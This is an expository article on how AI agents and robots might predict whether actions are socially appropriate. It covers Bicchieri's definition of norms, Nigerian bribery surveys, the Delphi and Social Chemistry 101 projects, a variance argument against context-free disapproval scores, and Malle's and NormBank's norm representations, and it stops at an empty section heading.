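# Social calculus: how an AI agent could predict whether an action is socially appropriate

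## What an agent must predict about an action before taking it

Social calculus is a formal method for predicting how people will judge an action in its setting. Researchers at the University of Central Florida developed it from 2012 onwards for agents, meaning robots and programs that choose their own actions. People predict all day, usually without noticing, which actions would come across as rude, unfair or out of place. An agent that works among people needs some way to make the same predictions about its own possible actions.

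When a woman touches an old friend's forearm while they talk at a party, the gesture is friendly, or so ordinary that neither of them notices it. If she does the same to a stranger in a bank queue, the stranger may well pull the arm away. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) mentions the rule against touching people one is not close to as an example of a prohibition that no law spells out. Newcomers to a country learn such rules by trial and error.

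An agent must predict how people will judge an action, given the actor, setting, audience and culture. The setting includes the place, the activity, the roles and relationships of the people involved, and the audience. The audience is also listed separately because two people who watch the same act can judge it differently. Appropriateness is how well an action fits the norms of its setting, as people of that culture judge it. It therefore depends on their judgements rather than the designer's. Cultures can also judge the same behaviour differently. Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a computational model of social norms*, point out that indirect speech may spare the listener's feelings, yet some cultures consider direct speech more polite.

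### What makes a rule a social norm

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) describes norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community in different situations. This description does not explain how to find out whether a particular norm exists. Bicchieri's account is more useful for that, because it defines norms through two expectations that a researcher can ask people about. Someone has an *empirical expectation* if she believes that enough other people follow the rule, and a *normative expectation* if she believes that enough other people think she ought to follow it. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow because they have both expectations.

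The full definition is more exact. Take a rule R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who

1. know that R exists and applies to situations of type S, and
2. prefer to conform to R in those situations, on condition that they believe (a) that enough of P conforms and (b) that enough of P expects them to conform.

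Some people conform only if (b) holds and they also believe that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

The words "on condition" distinguish a norm from a habit. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to, so tooth-brushing is a habit. With a norm, people act differently when their expectations change. She shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about her own payoff defects, because she gets more that way whatever the other player does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose two expectations hold, ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and cooperating alone last. Her best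 move now depends on what the other player does. If she stops expecting cooperation, she goes back to caring only about her payoff. To predict her choice, an observer therefore needs to know her expectations as well as the payoffs.

It also follows that a norm can exist while hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a people he described as starving hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could create a debt by offering help. Someone who counted favours would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though that norm was why they worked at night. Prohibitions raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because when everyone obeys one, there is nothing to observe.

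Counting behaviour can also lead an agent to mistake a widespread preference for a norm. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. They observe that many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand it of each other, so this is only a preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people also demand it of each other.

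This is close to Bicchieri's definition, but Malle and his co-authors state their conditions in terms of what a community does and demands, whereas Bicchieri states hers in terms of what individuals believe about the community. The difference matters mainly when people are wrong about each other, which they often are. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil, see every other woman wearing one, and conclude that the others must be sincere. Each woman conforms and says nothing. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately reject a practice but mistakenly believe that most others accept it.

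### Common, approved, legal and right

A survey of bribery in Nigeria shows how much these four things can differ. Hoffmann and Patel (2017), in *Collective Action on Corruption in Nigeria*, report on a 2016 survey of roughly 600 households in each of six states and the capital territory. Respondents answered separate questions about matters that an ordinary opinion poll would combine. They said whether an officer had asked them, or someone in their household, for money instead of going through the official process for a traffic violation, and how often this happened to others. They also said whether an officer should ask, whether it is wrong, and whether it is illegal. They then estimated how many out of ten people in their community would say that officers should ask, or that it is wrong. The questions used the term "direct payment" instead of "bribe".

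Most respondents knew that the practice was illegal, and many thought it wrong. In Enugu State, more than 90 per cent said it was both illegal and wrong. Yet the same respondents estimated that about half the people in their community thought officers *should* ask. An agent that learned Enugu's norms by asking residents what their neighbours think would have greatly overestimated the neighbours' support for the practice. Chatham House's *How harnessing public disapproval can enable collective action against corruption*, based on a later household survey in the same country, describes a similar pattern for bribery in the courts and fraud in public contracts. Large majorities found these practices unacceptable, saw them as commonly accepted, and often underestimated how many others disapproved.

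Inside the police and road agencies the expectations run the other way. According to Hoffmann and Patel, senior officers expect their juniors to collect money from drivers, and the takings are shared out and travel up the chain of command. An officer who refuses risks isolation, demotion or the loss of the job. Soliciting bribes is therefore a social norm among officers, in exactly Bicchieri's sense, even though the public condemns it. (The evidence for this part comes largely from interviews, so it is less firm than the household figures.)

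A police officer might offer to forget a fine of 10,000 naira in return for 5,000. Such an offer is common and illegal. The driver disapproves of it, but the officer's superior would disapprove if he did not make it. Whether the offer is appropriate depends on whose norms are used to judge it, which is why Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population and why a prediction has to name its audience. Whether the offer is right is a separate question. On Bicchieri's account, a moral rule does not need the support of expectations in the way a social norm does, so someone can go on believing that taking bribes is wrong in a police force where everybody takes them. Predicting other people's judgements therefore cannot settle what an agent should do when the appropriate act is not the right one.

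Hoffmann and Patel found no social norm of *giving* bribes, so a norm governs only one party to the exchange. Drivers pay because otherwise their vehicle is impounded and they have to go to a designated bank, then take the receipt to the agency. They also pay because they see other drivers paying.

The survey also covered government hospitals, where staff ask for money for a bed that should be free. Most respondents again knew that the request was illegal, but most also said that the staff should ask, and few thought it wrong. Hoffmann and Patel argue that people excuse an unofficial payment when they receive the service they need and think the institution could not run without the money. This is good evidence that people can condemn a request for an illegal payment at a checkpoint but tolerate one in a hospital. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, though. The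 checkpoint question was about a direct payment "instead of going through the official process", while the hospital question was only about payment for a bed. Interviewers did explain that they meant an illegitimate payment, but patients in these hospitals often cannot tell a proper charge from an improper one, so some respondents may have had an ordinary fee in mind.

### The two senses of "sanctioned"

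The verb "to sanction" can mean to endorse something or to penalise it, and the literature on norms uses both senses. When Bölöni and his co-authors write that a culture sanctions a value such as dignity or generosity, they mean that the culture recognises it and considers it desirable. For Malle and his co-authors, sanctions are consequences of a violation, such as criticism, isolation or punishment. For Bicchieri, sanctions may be positive or negative.

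From here on, the noun "sanction" means a reaction that conveys approval or disapproval, from a frown or praise to exclusion or a fine. "Culture-sanctioned" means recognised and endorsed by a culture as something its members should uphold. Someone may receive a sanction for honouring or neglecting a culture-sanctioned value.

Theorists disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. Malle and his co-authors leave them out because a community might uphold a norm without ever having punished anyone. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023) instead models a norm as only a pattern of sanctioning that everyone in the group applies. Bicchieri takes a position in between, holding that the prospect of a sanction influences some people but not others. Her version has an advantage for prediction because it allows for people who disapprove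 but do nothing.

### Where social calculus comes from

The term "social calculus" comes from a group around Ladislau Bölöni, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida. Their first papers appeared in 2012 and included models of soldiers and robots dealing with local people on a market patrol. Taranjeet Singh Bhatia's 2016 dissertation, *Quantitative Framework For Social Cultural Interactions*, which Bölöni supervised, brought the work together. Bhatia begins by noting that some actions are physically possible but socially unacceptable in a given culture. An agent therefore needs a model to evaluate how an action will affect the people involved, and Bhatia calls this evaluation "social calculus."

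He requires it to give a coherent explanation of why people act as they do and a plausible prediction of what they will do next. The 2018 paper tries to do both using the example of a confidence trick from the Spanish Steps in Rome, in which a seller gets tourists to pay too much for flowers although they know he is cheating them. Their behaviour makes little sense if they care only about money, but more if they also care about looking polite and dignified in front of a crowd. Explaining is easier than predicting, because a modeller who already knows how an encounter ended can adjust the numbers until the model reproduces the ending. But an agent deciding whether to act must predict the outcome of an encounter nobody has modelled yet.

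The group wanted to improve social simulations, which give misleading results when they ignore the norms of the people they represent, and characters in games and training programs, which are unrealistically brusque. It also had robots in mind, because a robot that breaks local norms annoys or confuses the people it is supposed to help. In 2018, designers who knew the culture usually scripted each interaction by hand, which was slow and had to be redone for every new scenario. A robot in an open-ended encounter cannot rely on a script. Bhatia could not simply borrow a theory from sociology or anthropology either, because those theories depend on a human observer's judgement, which is not available to software. In 2016 he assumed that a robot with the sensors of the time could locate people, recognise simple gestures, pick out key words and register the loudness and tone of a voice, but could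 not read faces as people do or follow the deeper meaning of speech.

In social calculus, Bölöni and his co-authors treat a norm as a requirement to keep certain culture-sanctioned values high in the eyes of oneself, one's peers and the public, and they put numbers on those values. Malle and his co-authors would say this describes values rather than norms, since in their terms a value such as dignity covers many actions across many contexts, while a norm prescribes what to do in a particular context. With social calculus, nobody has to write separate rules about touching someone's forearm at a party, in a bank and on a hospital ward. But someone still has to work out how much the touch adds to or takes from politeness in each place, and the method is only as good as those estimates.

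The agent first identifies the setting and its norms. It then identifies the cultural values at stake and the observers, each of whom has a point of view and beliefs about what is going on. Next, it estimates how much the action would raise or lower each value in each observer's eyes. It uses these estimates to predict how people are likely to react, and only then chooses what to do.

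## Disapproval scores that leave out the setting

A designer could skip most of these steps and give each action a single number for how bad people think it is. This context-free disapproval score estimates people's judgement from a description of the action without its setting. Such scores are easy to produce because a model can learn them from annotators' judgements of short phrases. An agent that can describe its next action can then use the model to predict how people would judge it. Two American projects, Social Chemistry 101 and Delphi, tried this on a large scale in 2020 and 2021.

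### From short phrases to a score

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered about 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations. Most were titles of posts from two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", for a total of 292,000 rules. Workers then picked out the action in each rule and labelled the rule and the action on 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree with the rule, how much cultural pressure there is for or against the action, and whether it is legal.

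Much of the setting is lost when workers write the rules, because each rule had to make sense without further explanation and apply to many situations. The instructions gave "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" as an example of a rule that is too specific. General rules suit a catalogue of norms, but they leave out details that affect how people react. One situation can also produce rules that support different judgments. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote both that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. A single score has to merge these rules, although the catalogue can keep them separate.

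Forbes and colleagues trained several language models on the catalogue to write rules and actions for situations outside their training data. Human raters checked whether the output matched its labels, and scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91 out of 1, depending on the label. GPT-2 XL, the model that followed the labels most consistently, scored 0.51 on the label for how good or bad an action is.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, by training an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million judgements, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry 101. A user typed a phrase such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and received a short verdict, in this case "it's bad". Each verdict corresponded to one of three labels, which were positive, negative and discretionary (the choice is up to the person). The public demonstration received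 over four million queries.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that Delphi's verdicts were correct for 92.8 per cent of held-out examples. Given no worked examples, GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. Delphi's score is good evidence that it could reproduce how American crowdworkers judge a written phrase, but much weaker evidence about how people would judge the act itself. The crowdworkers and the model saw the same words, so if a phrase left out where the act took place, neither had that information, and the omission did not affect the accuracy score.

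Delphi did take context into account when the user typed it in. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of ignoring a phone call from one's boss. Delphi judged this bad, and still bad during workdays, but justifiable in a meeting. So its score left out only the context missing from the phrase. This is still a serious limit for an agent that has to write the phrase itself, because the agent must already know which details matter.

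### The score as an average over imagined settings

An annotator who reads "reading" with no place mentioned has to imagine one. Let *d(a, s)* be the disapproval that people feel towards action *a* in setting *s*, and let *P(s | a)* be the share of annotators who imagine setting *s* when they read a description of *a*. If each annotator reports the disapproval that fits the setting she imagined, the average report is

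d(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · d(a, s).

This average is the context-free score. To see how far off it will be, take any single number *c* as the prediction for every setting. In a given setting the error is *d(a, s) − c*, which equals *[d(a, s) − d(a)] + [d(a) − c]*. Square this and average it over the settings, weighted by *P(s | a)*. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

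mean squared error = Varₛ[d(a, s)] + [d(a) − c]².

The second term is zero when *c* equals *d(a)*, so the context-free score is the best single number, and its mean squared error is the variance of disapproval across settings. More annotators or a larger model will make the estimate of the average more precise but cannot reduce that variance. A system like Delphi gives one verdict from a fixed list instead of an average. It does no better by this measure, because any number other than the average adds to the error.

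Ratings of reading in three places show the size of the problem. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a data set in which 555 Americans rated 37 behaviours in 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Subtracting each mean rating from 9 gives a disapproval score. If annotators imagine the three places equally often, the context-free score for reading is 2.74.

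| Setting | Mean appropriateness | Disapproval *d(a, s)* | Disapproval minus 2.74 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In class | 7.89 | 1.11 | −1.63 | 2.67 |
| In church | 6.43 | 2.57 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| On a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 4.55 | +1.81 | 3.26 |

The squared errors average 1.99 (the variance), so the typical error is the square root of that, or 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Chance explains little of these differences, since the median standard error of a rating in this data set was 0.32. The score of 2.74 is nearly right for a church, too harsh for a classroom and too lenient for a sidewalk, where people perhaps mind a reader who isn't watching where she is going.

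The calculation so far assumes that the agent meets the same mix of settings that the annotators imagined. If every annotator instead pictured a classroom, because the word "reading" made them think of one, the score would be 1.11. Weighting the three places equally, its mean squared error would be 4.66, which is 1.99 plus the square of the gap between 2.74 and 1.11. On the sidewalk, the score would be off by 3.44 points. The annotators would also agree closely with each other, so the score would look dependable. Agreement about a phrase may therefore only mean that everyone filled in the same missing details.

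### Why a correction for strict places is not enough

Reading might be an unusual example. Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, tested whether the appropriateness of ordinary behaviours generally depends this much on the place. They asked 52 undergraduates to judge how appropriate each of 15 behaviours would be in each of 15 situations. The behaviours, which included talking, kissing, belching and shouting, came from diaries that students had kept for a day.

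With a complete grid like this, a researcher can split every judgement into parts:

d(a, s) = m + A(a) + B(s) + C(a, s).

Here *m* is the overall average and *A(a)* is how much worse or better than average a behaviour is judged across all the situations. *B(s)* is how much a situation restricts behaviour in general, which Price and Bouffard called situational constraint. *C(a, s)* is the interaction, the part particular to this behaviour in this situation. They found that behaviours, situations and interactions each accounted for a substantial proportion of the variance in judgements. A second study, with 42 new participants and different measurement methods, gave some initial support to the idea that behaviours and situations differ in these ways.

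A single score per action captures *m + A(a)* at best. Averaged over all the behaviours in the grid, its squared error is the variance of *B* plus the variance of *C*. These two parts cause different kinds of error. Suppose there were no interaction, and a church added two points of disapproval to every action. The context-free scores would be wrong in church but would still rank the agent's options correctly, so an agent that only had to pick the least offensive option would choose correctly. If it also had to judge whether that option was acceptable, it would need one extra number for each place.

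Adding a score for the place to a score for the action cannot represent interaction, which can change which of two actions is worse. In a classroom, shouting presumably attracts more disapproval than reading, but at a football match a fan who reads may attract more than one who shouts. No choice of scores for actions and places can produce that reversal by addition. Price and Bouffard's finding that interactions matter is therefore stronger evidence against context-free scores than their finding that some places are stricter than others. The exact share would depend on which behaviours and situations a researcher included, and 52 students are a narrow sample of judges, but people outside universities probably also take account of where they are.

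An agent may still not need a separate score for every behaviour in every situation. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* used the same kind of ratings and found four clusters of situations and four of behaviours. Certain clusters of behaviour were uniquely appropriate in certain clusters of situations. An agent could therefore remove part of the error by identifying which type of situation it was in.

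### What a named place still leaves out

A score for "reading in church" is better than a score for "reading", but it still omits much of what observers respond to, including who is acting. In an example from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Carnegie Council suggests that poorer families may see this as biased towards the rich. The right verdict on $15,000 is also hard to judge without knowing whose money it is. Who the action affects matters too. Forbes and colleagues note that calling the police on one's neighbours might be worse if the neighbours are African American, because of racial profiling.

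Whether an action is appropriate also depends on who is watching or listening. Late-night mowing is rude because it disturbs the neighbours, and Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi one version with neighbours in town and another with neighbours who cannot hear the noise. An observer's beliefs can matter even more than her presence. Another of their phrases was "skipping work when you pretend to be sick". A manager who believes the story will probably be sympathetic, while a colleague who knows the truth may be annoyed. A single score for the absence cannot be right for both.

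The scores also leave out culture, since one culture is built into them. Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America, and Jiang and colleagues describe their annotators as mainly educated, white Americans. Delphi had picked up some facts about other countries. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it also rated eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where people consider this unclean and offensive. Differences within the United States are harder to study because the public version of Social Chemistry 101 omits the annotators' demographics. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) used 400 of its rules that had 50 annotators each, and the annotators' gender, age and income had to be requested from the dataset's creators.

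Finally, an action's score doesn't show how much disapproval the alternative would meet. Social Chemistry 101 includes the rule that people should report crimes, which conflicts with being friends with one's neighbours. If "calling the police on my neighbours" has a high disapproval score, an agent that avoids high scores will keep quiet. But keeping quiet may also offend, for example if another neighbour was the victim. The agent needs to compare *d(a, s)* with the disapproval it would meet for doing nothing in the same setting. Delphi was also trained to rank two described actions, which is the right kind of comparison, but this had the same difficulty with unstated settings.

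### Critics of Delphi and the replies

Delphi drew criticism as soon as it was public. According to Carnegie Council, visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website carried a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues later measured part of the problem by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 per cent of cases overall, and in about 6 per cent of those concerning economic status. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the apparent bias may therefore have come from the ambiguity of "have the right", which can describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

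Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole task and call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". The model would need a representative sample of all possible situations, and they doubt that anyone could say what would make a sample representative. This is the problem of *P(s | a)* again, since nobody chose the settings that the annotators imagined. They also point out that the phrases present acts without a setting, and cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. If that holds more widely, even a long written description would not be enough to fully predict reactions to the real event.

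They also complain that the data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is health advice. It gave "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both for Mormons, where the reason is religious, and for pregnant women, where it is medical. Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection, arguing that recent moral psychology finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That is a reasonable defence for putting rudeness and cruelty in the same data set, but not for including health advice. To predict disapproval, an agent has to distinguish acts that would offend people from acts that would only make them worry for the person doing them, and "bad" can mean either.

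The deeper dispute is whether a system can predict moral judgements without making them. Talat and colleagues argue that the average opinion of a population is not a system of ethics, because people work out ethics through debate and dissent. They add that a machine which outputs "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intended, and that nobody can hold the machine responsible. Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed Delphi to describe the judgements of particular people, that they do not endorse those judgements, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Against the charge that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, they cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. They accept that crowds share prejudices and, following the philosopher John Rawls, propose using general principles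 to correct the patterns found in ordinary judgements.

This reply is adequate if the score is used only to describe people's judgments. Predicting that most Americans would call an act rude is fine, provided the prediction names the population, which Delphi's bare verdicts did not. But the reply does not justify an agent that always takes the action with the lowest predicted disapproval, because that agent has made the prediction its own rule. The objection about missing settings also applies even when the score is used only as a description.

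### Supplying the missing context

Jiang and colleagues built two repaired versions of Delphi, both of which still judge only what the user typed. For Delphi+, they selected about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, had annotators correct the answers, and retrained the model. The failure rate on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Delphi-Hybrid splits a phrase into parts, gathers Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten general moral rules such as "do not kill". It then searches for the largest consistent set of verdicts and takes a majority vote. This raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on difficult queries from the public and lowered it by 2 per cent on ordinary examples.

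Work on defeasible norms, whose verdicts can be overturned by an added fact, comes closer to the problem. Killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong again. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such situations with added context of varying complexity. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases they also matched the size of the shift. That is impressive, but the researchers had already chosen the facts that mattered and put them into words.

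ClarifyDelphi, a system that Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2023, tries to find those facts by generating a question about the context of a bare description. Its training rewards questions whose possible answers would push Delphi's verdict in opposite directions. The variance formula shows why this reward makes sense. In the reading example, the variance is 1.99 before any question. Asking whether the reader is in a church reduces the expected variance only to 1.97, because a "no" leaves both extremes, the classroom and the sidewalk. Asking whether she is on a sidewalk reduces it to 0.36. A robot in the street cannot question everyone around it, but it could use the same calculation to decide what to look for first.

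### Acts that people condemn almost everywhere

A context-free score is accurate when *d(a, s)* varies little between settings. This is most likely for serious wrongs. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) draws on questionnaires that ask whether an act would be acceptable in another place or time, or if an authority allowed it. People tend to answer no for moral wrongs such as killing, and are more willing to answer yes for breaches of convention. Olson concludes that an agent must learn conventions from other people but needs some fixed moral principles that bad data cannot overturn.

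A model that uses context can do worse on these acts than one that ignores it. Jiang and colleagues mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query on which Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make. A fixed high disapproval score for genocide would have been safer than letting the model take the jobs into account. According to Discover Magazine, the developers also found that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts. Their example was running a red light, which they said being in a hurry should never excuse.

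It is hard to decide which acts belong on the list. Olson relies on a line between morals and conventions that the moral psychologists cited by Jiang and colleagues dispute. Illegality is also an unreliable guide. Annotators for Social Chemistry 101 generally thought nearly everyone would condemn illegal acts, but many Nigerians in Hoffmann and Patel's survey accepted illegal payments for a hospital bed. Even a grave-sounding phrase such as "killing a bear" can cover acts that people judge very differently. A designer can avoid the theoretical dispute by having people from the relevant culture rate each act in many settings, including emergencies, and keeping a single score only for acts whose disapproval ratings stay high in all of them.

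## What an agent must know about a setting and its norms

A robot that brings medication to a hospital patient should be quiet in the patient's room but also announce itself when it comes in. It has to recognise the room and what is going on there, and know its own role and the roles of the people present. It also has to know that both norms apply and which takes priority. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses a nurse's assistant like this as its main example. Its method builds on the requirements for a norm-competent agent that Malle and colleagues published in 2019.

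### Writing a norm down

The 2020 method stores each norm as a list of five items:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

*S* is the community, *C* the context (roughly, the setting) and *A* the action. *D* is whether the norm prescribes *A* (people should do it) or prohibits it, and *f* is how forcefully people in the community demand this of each other. *P* is prevalence, the extent to which the community follows the norm. *D* and *f* can be combined into one scale, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for optional actions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. English has words for many points on this scale, and Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on their order. For example, "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden", and "suggested" is weaker than "required".

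A norm's force and prevalence usually rise together, but an agent needs to know both. When a norm is dying out, people may still demand obedience after many of them have stopped obeying. An agent that judged the norm's force by behaviour alone would then underestimate the disapproval it would meet. The agent can also store a range of uncertainty with each estimate. Without that range, it might store a 0 both for an action it knows is optional and for one it knows nothing about.

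An agent could also learn to behave well without storing any norms, by repeating whatever earns a reward, but the 2019 requirements rule this out as a complete solution. Such an agent has learned only which action is best, so it cannot report which norm it followed or notice that two norms conflict. An agent that learns by watching people can also misunderstand roles. After observing a class, it might conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the norms the students follow.

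An agent that watches people also has to tell norms from shared preferences. Malle and colleagues suggest checking whether people act in much the same way and whether they give up something they want by doing so. At an ice-cream stand, people queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in different ways, and they queue even though everyone would rather order immediately. To use the second clue, an agent has to work out what people wanted and what they gave up, which no norm-learning algorithm could do in 2019. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend that designers supply a starting set of norms, which the agent then updates from instruction, observation, people's approval or disapproval, and answers to its own questions.

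### Recognising the setting

An agent may need to know the place, the people in it, the time of day and its own role to identify a setting. Malle and colleagues describe two ways to get from such features to norms. The agent can decide which setting it is in and then activate all the norms for that setting. Or it can skip identifying the setting and let single features activate norms directly, so that someone giving a speech activates the norm of keeping quiet.

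An agent that chooses its norms by identifying the setting will apply a whole set of wrong ones if it mistakes a funeral reception for a party. An agent that responds to single features will make smaller mistakes. For example, it may fall silent for a speech on television.

An agent can also combine norms to recognise a setting. Suppose that "be quiet" applies in libraries and hospital wards, and "clean your hands" applies in wards and restaurant kitchens. If a scene activates both norms, the agent is probably on a ward and can look for a bed to check. Designers can make recognition easier by keeping a robot in one kind of place, such as a nursing home, and listing the signs of each setting it is likely to meet there. Such help mattered more in 2019, when machines could classify objects fairly well but could not recognise who was doing what in which role.

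### Experiments on norms and settings

If people's norms are tied to settings, seeing a setting should bring its norms to mind. Malle, Rosen and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 80 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, each saw pictures of four of eight settings, which included a library, a boardroom, a beach and a cave. They had a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here", depending on the condition. The researchers then took the ten prescriptions and ten prohibitions mentioned most often for each setting, 80 of each in total. Of these, 70 prescriptions but only 37 prohibitions appeared in just one setting.

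These figures probably exaggerate how specific norms are to each setting, because a cave and a restaurant have little in common. A library and a museum would have shared more norms. People with a minute to type may also leave out norms that apply in many places.

The second experiment supports this reading. In it, 100 people saw four settings, one at a time, and judged whether each of 14 actions was prescribed there or, in the other condition, prohibited. Half the actions came from that setting's list and half from the lists for other settings. On average, more than 90 per cent of participants accepted a setting's own prescriptions, but about half accepted those from other settings. The gap was smaller for prohibitions, with about 80 per cent accepting the setting's own and about 70 per cent accepting those from other settings.

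The response times are better evidence that settings bring norms to mind. Participants recognised a setting's own prescriptions faster than those from other settings, which suggests that the picture had already brought those prescriptions to mind. They recognised prohibitions more slowly, and no faster when the prohibitions belonged to the setting shown. Malle, Rosen and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for every setting it enters, because people will think of these at once and expect the robot to follow them. Prescriptions are also more useful for planning, since a single prescription specifies an action, while a prohibition only rules one out. Many prohibitions seem to hold across settings, so a designer could store those once and record the exceptions.

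### Deciding which norm gives way

Some conflicts between norms disappear when the agent describes the setting more precisely. The hospital robot may have one norm to be quiet in a patient's room and another to answer when the patient asks something. If it treats a room where the patient has asked a question as a separate setting, it can answer in that setting and otherwise stay quiet.

When two norms still conflict, Malle, Rosen and colleagues compare their force. Suppose the prohibition on speaking in the patient's room has a force of −0.5 and the prescription to announce oneself when delivering medication has a force of +0.8. The robot can't follow both, so it should follow the stronger one and speak. If the patient is asleep and the prohibition rises to −0.9, the robot should stay silent.

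The same scale can include the robot's own task. "Be efficient" might be a mild prescription with a force of 0.3, which would rarely justify rudeness. The robot is penalized for breaking norms but not rewarded for obeying them, because otherwise it could accumulate endless rewards for prohibitions it wasn't breaking.

A robot that minimises the total force of the norms it breaks would break one norm with a force of 0.9 to avoid breaking four minor courtesy norms with a force of 0.3 each, because those four add up to 1.2. People would be unlikely to accept this if the stronger norm protected a patient's health. Malle, Rosen and colleagues suggest a possible safeguard, a fixed threshold of force that determines when the robot must consult a supervisor before breaking one norm to follow another.

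### Teaching the norms to a robot

In the 2020 method, designers first collect norms through experiments like these and add others from training manuals and interviews with the people concerned. They record the force of each norm in a table, in the cell for its setting and action. Most cells stay empty, and if an action has no entry for a setting, the robot treats it as irrelevant there.

People from the community where the robot will work then correct the table in a Norm Learning Game. A teacher describes the setting and the task to the robot in writing, for example that it is at the front desk and must take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher can point out that it has misunderstood the setting, missed a norm or misjudged how strong a norm is. Later rounds take place in virtual reality, and the robot starts work only when it has become reliable.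 Because mistakes in the game harm nobody, it is useful for teaching prohibitions, which a robot can rarely learn by observation.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues report results only for identifying norms. They had not yet fully tested a robot taught this way, so it was unclear how many corrections the robot would need or what it should do when its teachers disagreed.

### NormBank and the effect of one more constraint

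In such a table, every new circumstance requires another setting with its own norms. *NormBank* (2023), a collection of situational norms, instead describes a setting by its parts. Its framework, SCENE, is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre, where people play roles in a scene. An entry links a judgement to a setting, roles and environmental constraints such as the noise level. The settings came from two existing knowledge resources, and language models listed the roles for each. Feedback from annotators led to an added class of restrictions for places where formality, religion or exclusiveness limits who may attend and what they may do.

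An invented entry about talking in a normal voice shows how constraints can change a judgement. Each row keeps all the constraints above it.

| Constraint added | Type | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Setting | Inappropriate |
| The speaker is a librarian helping a reader | Role | Appropriate |
| An exam is taking place in the room | Restriction | Inappropriate |
| Smoke is coming under the door | Environment | Appropriate |

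Each added fact can reverse the judgement, as with killing a bear, so an agent that finds an entry matching its situation must still look for a more specific one that might give a different judgement.

Adding constraints should reduce the error that comes from averaging over settings, but it requires far more data. NormBank's taxonomy contains 404 environmental constraints, which give 81,406 possible pairs and about 10.9 million possible sets of three for a single behaviour in a single setting. Many of these combinations are impossible or make no difference, but too many remain for annotators to check one by one. An agent will therefore often have to guess from similar entries, and it is most likely to guess wrong when one unusual fact changes whether the behaviour is appropriate.

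### SONAR, a robot with stored norms

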